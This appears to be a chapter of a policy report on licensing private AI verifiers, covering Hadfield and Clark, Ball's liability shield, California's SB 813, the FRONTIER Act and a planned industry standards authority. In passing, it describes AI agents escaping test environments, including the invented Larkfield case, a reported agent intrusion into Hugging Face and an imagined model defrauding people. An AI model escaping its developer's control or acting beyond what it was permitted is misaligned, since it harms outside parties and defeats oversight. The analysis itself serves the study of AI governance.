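Catastrophes are too rare for an agency to judge verifiers by whether one happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent under a strict verifier and 1 percent under a lax one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 99 percent under the strict verifier (0.999¹⁰) and about 90 percent under the lax one (0.99¹⁰). An agency that sees no disaster in a decade has therefore learned almost nothing about which kind of verifier it licensed.

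Hadfield and Clark give the example of frontier models being used to make biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed *red-teaming* company, whose staff try to get harmful output from a model despite its safeguards. A group of experts would decide which companies deserve a licence. The experts would ask whether a company's work justifies high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make a model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. They would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, and revise their view as they learned more. Numerical requirements might follow. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit testers such as METR and Apollo Research to grow, or to become businesses, once the law guarantees them customers.

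The experts would thus measure whether a skilled attacker gets past the safeguards, which they can observe, instead of an outcome they can't. A government could also hire its own attackers to test models that a verifier had passed, as Hadfield and Clark suggest in their drone example. If those attackers succeeded in an afternoon, the verifier would have to explain why it had passed the model.

However, judging whether a test is state-of-the-art requires a great deal of knowledge about testing, so the government still needs the expertise it lacked at the start, only in fewer people. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model may ease the problem of recruiting experts but won't remove it. Even that could be a big improvement, because a government might hire fifteen excellent specialists when it could never hire several hundred. But those specialists would be judging methods, whereas under the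 general theory, officials set a goal and leave the methods to the market.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is reasonable for biological misuse, but not yet for every catastrophe that a frontier law is meant to prevent. Officials already have lists of dangerous toxins, and biologists have some idea of what people can do with them without AI. Experts have much less knowledge to draw on when they judge tests of whether a model would evade its developer's control. A licence in that area might show only that a verifier used the methods that experts respected at the time.

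### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the licensed private bodies but drops the requirement to use them. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that backs legislation for private AI verifiers.

Under Ball's plan, a developer would join in return for a liability shield. Tort law allows people to sue a company whose carelessness contributed to harm they suffered. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan a fraud, the victims might sue the developer for failing to prevent it, and a court would have to decide what reasonable care required. Certification would protect the developer from that claim.

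The LessWrong post *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a scheme in which a private body audits each developer once a year and can remove the liability shield of any developer that doesn't comply with its standards. The government periodically audits and relicenses the private body, and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

The shield doesn't protect a developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it covers only misuse by other people. *Liability for Misuse of Models* quotes a passage in which Ball imagines an OpenAI model escaping from a test and defrauding people online. He writes that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability for this".

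Fathom's plan combines the two proposals. Government bodies define the safety outcomes and competing certifiers write the detailed standards, as Hadfield and Clark propose, and developers who comply receive liability protection, as Ball proposes. Hadfield developed the plan with Fathom's Andrew Freedman, and it reached California's legislature as SB 813, according to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*. In the version Fathom backed, California's attorney general would have accredited the certifiers, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.

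Hadfield and Clark leave some room for this change. Most of their 2026 article describes a legal duty to buy oversight, but near the end they write more loosely of giving companies incentives to buy it. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman write that private governance can do things the government can't, but can't replace what only the government can do.

### What a mandate and a shield reward

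A mandate requires a developer to have a verifier in order to operate, so the developer can only choose which one, while a liability shield also lets it forgo certification if it decides that isn't worth the trouble.

A developer gains by joining if the shield saves it more in expected damages each year than certification costs, including any changes the verifier demands. This ignores legal fees and reputation. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a lawsuit that the shield would have blocked, and would owe $500 million in damages if it lost. The shield is then worth $10 million a year. The developer would accept an audit and repairs that cost $6 million a year, but it would turn down a verifier whose demands cost $30 million, however sensible they were. The threat of lawsuits therefore limits how strict a verifier can be when joining is voluntary.

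A mandate has no such limit, because a developer can't escape a costly demand by leaving the scheme. But it is politically difficult, since a legislature has to impose the duty over the industry's objections and later legislatures have to keep funding oversight. Ball's version should be much easier to pass. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, he calls it "all upside" from a developer's perspective, since a developer can leave at any time and lose only the shield. That is a good argument to make to developers, but people whom their models might harm have less reason to like the scheme.

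The shield would make injured third parties lose claims they might otherwise have won. In comments on a draft policy report, LawAI argued that liability is especially useful for protecting third parties, because they can't negotiate precautions with the developer in advance. It also warned that safe harbours are risky while the size of the dangers and the value of the safeguards remain uncertain. A shield may also weaken precautions. An uncertified developer has a reason to go beyond the usual standard, because one more safeguard might prevent a ruinous lawsuit, but that reason is weaker once the developer is certified and the shield blocks many of those lawsuits.

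The shield from lawsuits also gives its supporters a reason to keep liability law burdensome. A critique in The Dispatch points out that developers will join only if they fear being sued, so a reform that eased the law would undermine the scheme.

A shield against customer misuse does very little about models that a developer uses only internally, because those models have no customers. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general vision but ties it to AI that companies develop under market incentives. Some of the most serious risks could arise before a model reaches the market.

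Legislators can also choose something in between. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets certification help a company in court without fully shielding it, while the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would impose a mandate on the largest developers, according to LawAI.

### Larkfield buys oversight

Suppose first that Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment, operates under a mandate. One outcome the state requires is that agents under test make no unauthorised contact with outside computers.

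Outcome-based licensing works well here because the contacts happen often enough for an agency to count them and act before anyone gets hurt. Larkfield's verifier might install software that records all traffic leaving the environment. The software would catch the next escape, whereas an inspector could easily visit on a day when everything worked. The verifier could order the repair and fine Larkfield if it refused. Larkfield could dismiss the verifier but would have to hire another.

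The count could mislead the agency, though. A verifier with good monitoring software would report more escapes than one that only read Larkfield's policies, and so might look worse at its job. The agency would need its own tests to correct for this. If Larkfield switched to the less thorough verifier, Clark and Hadfield's rule on handing over test results would let the new verifier learn about the fault as soon as it took over, a benefit they didn't mention.

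Ball's scheme would put less pressure on Larkfield. If an escaped agent damaged a stranger's computer, no customer would have misused the model, so the shield that comes with certification wouldn't protect Larkfield from lawsuits over this fault. The verifier could still demand the repair and threaten to remove the shield, which would leave Larkfield open to lawsuits over other harms.

Larkfield's managers would weigh that loss against delaying the release by a week for the repair. If a rival was about to launch, they might leave the scheme, release on time and apply to rejoin later. But they would have a written warning about the fault, and if an agent later damaged someone's computer, the owner's lawyers would ask to see that warning.

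## Licensed verifiers in California, Connecticut and Congress

By December 2026, California and Connecticut had each given the state a role in approving private AI verifiers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. All three draw on the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, but California's legislators kept less and less of it as they amended their bill.

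### How SB 813 changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's voluntary scheme. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for renewable three-year terms. Applicants had to submit a plan for keeping the risks of the models they certified at an acceptable level, including risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or get out of their developer's systems. Certifiers had to withdraw the certificate of any model that stopped meeting their requirements.

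In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The person suing could still have won with enough evidence of carelessness. This protection was weaker than Ball's shield but broader, because it would have helped even a developer whose own agent had escaped from a test.

The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, which would have been developers' clearest reason to hire a certifier. It also moved supervision of the certifiers from the attorney general to a new specialist body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The certifiers got their current name, independent verification organizations (IVOs), in this version. An IVO would have had to carry out the plan in its application and report each year on whether existing safeguards were adequate. The commission would have advised other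 state agencies on AI and could have charged IVOs fees to cover its costs.

Legislators then also removed the commission. They first narrowed its work to auditors and IVOs, and at one stage would have let another proposed body, the e-Safety Advisory Commission, do that work instead. They finally gave it to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency that oversees the Department of Technology. The state Senate approved the final text 37–0 on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The law doesn't require developers to do anything, which makes the easy vote less surprising.

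### What California enacted

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed law, which is in sections 8898 to 8898.4 of California's Government Code. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifications they need, and when it will suspend or end their designation.

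An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency has to consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether the assessed company controls the applicant, and whether the applicant depends on that company for its operations or management. An IVO may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

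That last rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it still lets the developer hire another IVO the next year. An IVO with few clients may fear that more than losing a bonus.

The agency must have procedures for considering misconduct when it decides whether to suspend or end a designation, including misleading statements in audit reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conflicts of interest that impair independence. The law lets the agency decide how serious a failure must be to justify either action. It also sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

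A companion law, AB 1405, creates the state's compulsory register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Legislators removed a provision that would have let SB 813 take effect only if AB 1405 also passed. If the agency meets its deadline, auditors could apply for the optional credential a year before the compulsory register opens.

SB 813 explicitly does not require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. No one can hold a developer liable solely because it failed to meet a standard under the law.

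Audits have some value in court. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge or jury can take the audit into account and still find that the developer was careless. The clause doesn't mention the audit's results, but a sensible court would presumably want to know them. A bad report could easily help the person suing, so a developer that expects one has a reason not to order an audit.

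The public will learn more about the IVOs than about the companies they assess. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The January version would also have required the report to discuss whether safeguards were adequate. The signed law requires neither that discussion nor the findings of any particular audit.

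California also doesn't set a level of safety for developers to reach, although setting one is the first step in Hadfield and Clark's design. The agency will convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must then state publicly that publishing its criteria doesn't amount to endorsing any AI system. The state will therefore credential IVOs as competent to assess risk without telling them how much risk is too much.

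The law is better understood as preparation for compulsory audits than as the "landmark" that Sen. McNerney's office called it. The office also said that the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. If the legislature later makes audits compulsory, as Newsom's administration recommended in November, California will already have criteria for judging auditors and perhaps a few approved ones. Until then, the law depends on developers volunteering to be assessed.

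### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's 2026 pilot allows up to five approved verifiers. Certification there can help a company in court, which gives companies somewhat more reason to take part than a credential alone would.

A pilot is a reasonable way to test a market that hardly exists yet. Connecticut could learn whether qualified verifiers apply, whether developers hire them and what the work costs. It would learn much less about whether certification prevents disasters, for the reasons given in the previous section. Limiting the pilot to five verifiers should keep supervision manageable, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one.

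Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, a duty that California's legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it. The Illinois bill passed shortly before members of Congress released their own first draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These states are trying to solve different parts of the same problem. Requiring audits guarantees that auditors will have customers, but not that the auditors will be competent or strict. State approval can address competence and strictness, but it has little effect if developers don't hire the approved auditors. The FRONTIER Act would combine an audit requirement with approval of auditors.

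### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their broader June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

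| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large frontier developer** | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor each year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
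| **Very large frontier developer** | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO |

A developer enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both financial thresholds, counting its affiliates' money as well as its own. This exempts small companies, as intended, but could also exempt a very well-funded laboratory with little revenue. A company that raised $20 billion from investors to train models for internal use and earned only $40 million would avoid both the annual audit and the licensed verifier. Such a company would be unusual, but its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

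The thresholds could also become outdated. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to bring those models within the Act.

### Audits of compliance and assessments of adequacy

The bill separates the two questions that SB 53 left open, whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it follows its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

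The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, explain any important departures, and examine whether the senior staff in charge had enough authority. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could still get a favorable audit by complying with a weak framework, but the bill limits this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

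Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their framework, management and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would assess them continuously and report at least every six months. Under the formal procedure, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft the government hadn't seen. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the response.

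If an IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send a further report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another verifier reached the same result.

The IVO would have a right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any important limits on what it could examine.

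The IVO would measure all this against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This gives verifiers an outcome set by government, as Hadfield and Clark want, but the outcome seems poorly chosen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $20 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk. Now suppose that a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected cost by $10 billion. On a plain reading, the definition doesn't require the safeguard, because the model already passes without it. A court deciding whether the developer had been careless would probably ask why it hadn't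 bought such a cheap safeguard.

The standard also permits more risk from more useful models, even though the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. And the developer would supply most of the forecasts of a model's benefits. The Under Secretary's regulations could make the test stricter, for instance by requiring every safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

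### Commerce Department licences

An organisation seeking an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

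The bill is much stricter than California's law about revoking licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose plan was materially misleading, whose methods had become obsolete, or that had lost its independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, whether or not a disaster had happened. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making it.

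This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage an IVO to list every weakness it can think of to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The Under Secretary's staff would need considerable expertise of their own to tell a careful report from a defensive one.

The IVO could recommend corrective action but could not order it or fine anyone. The bill would penalise a developer up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to its report. It lists no penalty for ignoring a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. An IVO would therefore have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, and would be more like an inspector whose report reaches the authorities.

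The bill's liability shield protects verifiers, not developers. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be held liable.

Verifiers probably need some protection from liability. A disaster could cost far more than a verifier is worth, and few organisations would enter the market if one missed fault could bankrupt them. But credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008, and officials did little to supervise them. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Under Secretary to supervise verifiers more effectively. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the market's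 capacity and independence.

Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on a client. If the department used its full 180 days to write the rules and then issued a licence immediately, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill's enactment. If no qualified organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

### Emergency orders

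An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model. This power would apply to all three tiers, and the Secretary could act without waiting for a verifier.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each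 time.

Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. These powers would fill a gap in the voluntary schemes, where nobody can stop a release. A private verifier would provide technical evidence, and a public official would decide whether to act on it.

The same provision would bar the President and all other agencies from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, except through this procedure. Developers would get more predictable treatment, but if the Secretary didn't want to act, the rest of the government could have few options.

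### The dispute over state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

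California's SB 813 might well survive the federal bill, because it places duties on auditors and a state agency instead of developers. Illinois's audit requirement almost certainly would not survive. The federal bill would therefore replace that requirement with a stricter one for the largest companies, but only after a delay that depends on the Commerce Department.

State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. Their state legislatures could not make those rules stricter.

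The June draft would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill covers a narrower subject, but its limits on states have no end date.

### Supporters, critics and rivals

Supporters of the bill stress that it applies to few companies and doesn't write particular tests into law. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised it in a statement from Representative Obernolte's office for focusing on a handful of developers and sparing startups. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which also supports the bill, argued that legislators who try to write perfect, permanent rules will fail because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

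The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national AI rulebook. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue, and it depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It had also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad state AI law, but he signed it.

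Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that the government should conduct the reviews itself. That would stop developers from choosing their reviewers, but the government would have to recruit enough specialists to examine every covered developer. Because there are so few very large developers, this might not take many more people than supervising the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

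A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, focuses on stopping dangerous systems. His AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and that an operator offering such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

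Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agent began it inside an OpenAI test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

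The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to catch such a case, because it covers internal use and treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident even if it causes no injury. But the act doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue that an agent that took its test instructions too far was never out of control.

### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded only its introduction and referral to two House committees. Other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

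In November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. It would also require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

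The revision would make it much easier for states such as Illinois to keep their own audit requirements. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. If a state required audits of more companies but did not license the auditors, its law would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another, and developers would have good reason to ask a court whether it was more protective.

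The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to a leadership post, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from going further. Democrats therefore seem likely to pursue some form of mandatory outside checks, though they could choose a different design from the FRONTIER Act's.

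Democrats would still need the President's signature or many Republican votes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and earlier in 2026 it told Utah legislators that a state bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for cooperation between the parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

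### Larkfield under each law

Under SB 813, Larkfield, the invented developer with the leaky test environment, would not have to hire an IVO. If it did, it could choose an audit that didn't cover the environment. If an agent later damaged a stranger's computer, Larkfield could mention the audit in court, but the owner's lawyers would presumably point out what the auditor had not examined.

If Larkfield counted as a large developer, the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, which promises "appropriately isolated" environments. The auditor might arrive months after the release. Larkfield might also have to report an agent's escape within 72 hours if the escape counted as loss of control.

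As a very large developer, Larkfield would already have an IVO with access to its systems and staff. Suppose the IVO had found Larkfield's safeguards acceptable, then heard about the fault from the two engineers two weeks before the release. Once it concluded that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report, and Larkfield would have seven more to respond. If both used all their time, Larkfield's response would arrive on the day of the release. The IVO could act faster and would have good reason to, because its licence might depend on having identified the problem.

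The IVO could tell Larkfield to repair the environment before releasing the model, but it couldn't make the company wait. The Secretary of Commerce could force a delay, but only after deciding that the fault presented an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that occasionally reaches someone else's computer probably doesn't meet that threshold. Larkfield could therefore release the model on time, though the Under Secretary would have the warning and the company would have to explain what it was doing about the fault.

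### How much of the regulatory market each text adopts

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must developers hire a verifier? | What it takes from the regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 813, 2025 version** | Replaced by later versions | No | Certifiers approved by the attorney general, with a presumption of reasonable care as the reward |
| **SB 813, January 2026 version** | Replaced by later versions | No | Approved verifiers under a specialist state commission, with no reward in court |
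| **SB 813, as signed** | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | State approval of verifiers, but no required level of safety; an audit is relevant in court |
| **Connecticut's pilot** | Adopted in 2026 | No | Up to five approved verifiers, whose certification can help a company in court |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Enacted | Yes, an auditor | The duty to pay for an outside check |
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Yes, if very large | A government outcome, competing licensed verifiers, a duty to hire one, and revocation; verifiers can't issue orders or fines |

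## The developers' plan for a standards authority of their own

While legislators worked on licensed verifiers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the largest frontier developers, began planning an oversight body of their own. The original idea was for a body under federal supervision, but by late September 2026 the companies reportedly meant to go ahead without the government.

### Hassabis's proposal

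In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a "Standards Body" to test the most capable models before their release. Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

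The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". The rule would cover models from any country, including open models that anyone can download. Developers would share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether they tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but Hassabis wanted it to write its own eventually and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

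Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise roadmap for the move to compulsory testing, along with independent audits.

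Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, which would have to cover expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. He wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Some would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, serving alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. He didn't say who would appoint them.

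Developers had a practical reason to want their own standards authority. A month earlier, the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year.

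Amodei's proposal was stronger and called for a federal agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's version attracted more varied support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC.

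### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but it has much more power than the term "self-regulation" suggests. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

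That power rests on a federal law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA. FINRA files any rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and in most cases must approve it before it takes effect. Anyone who thinks a rule favours the biggest brokers can therefore object to a public agency.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm or an individual broker. A firm that must belong to FINRA to trade has to stop trading if it is expelled. A firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court of appeals.

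The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that FINRA's board must also have more public governors than industry ones. It adds that this doesn't rule out conflicts of interest, because public governors can have them too, and they can change over time.

Critics still say that FINRA is too gentle. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label risky firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought that at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG's clients may gain from that conclusion, but Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss. Fines on AI developers would have the same weakness unless they exceeded what a company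 gained by releasing a model early.

### From a federal body to a private one

The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working with Anthropic and Google, and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

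Most other known details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described a plan to create the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) gave the tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but had not independently verified the report.

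The companies had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have created a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved. On this account, the companies failed to get federal supervision rather than escaping it, and the private body might still become a first step towards a public one.

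The reported authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not yet decided whether the authority would also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group had discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, but had not yet contacted some of them.

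None of these reports specifies who would own the authority, how the founders would share its costs, or who would choose its board. The plan may still include Hassabis's independent majority, but nobody has confirmed this. The companies don't appear to have launched the authority, published a charter or named a head by early December 2026. When the companies' leaders renewed calls for regulation on 30 November, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) summarised several new proposals without mentioning the authority.

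### Supervised enforcer or peer reviewer

Both FINRA and INPO count as self-regulation, although they do very different jobs. The table compares them with the authority as reported.

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must companies join?** | Yes, by federal law, with narrow exceptions | No, but every US nuclear operator has | No; terms of membership undecided |
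| **Who governs it?** | A board with more public than industry governors | Its own chief executive and the heads of member companies | Unknown |
| **Who pays?** | Members | Members | Unknown, presumably the founders |
| **Who approves its rules?** | Usually the SEC | INPO and its members | No government body |
| **How does it check companies?** | It examines firms and monitors trading | Its teams review each plant about every two years | Outside auditors and testers; its own role undecided |
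| **What is its strongest penalty?** | Expulsion, which can end a firm's business | Suspension, after which a plant can still run | Unknown |
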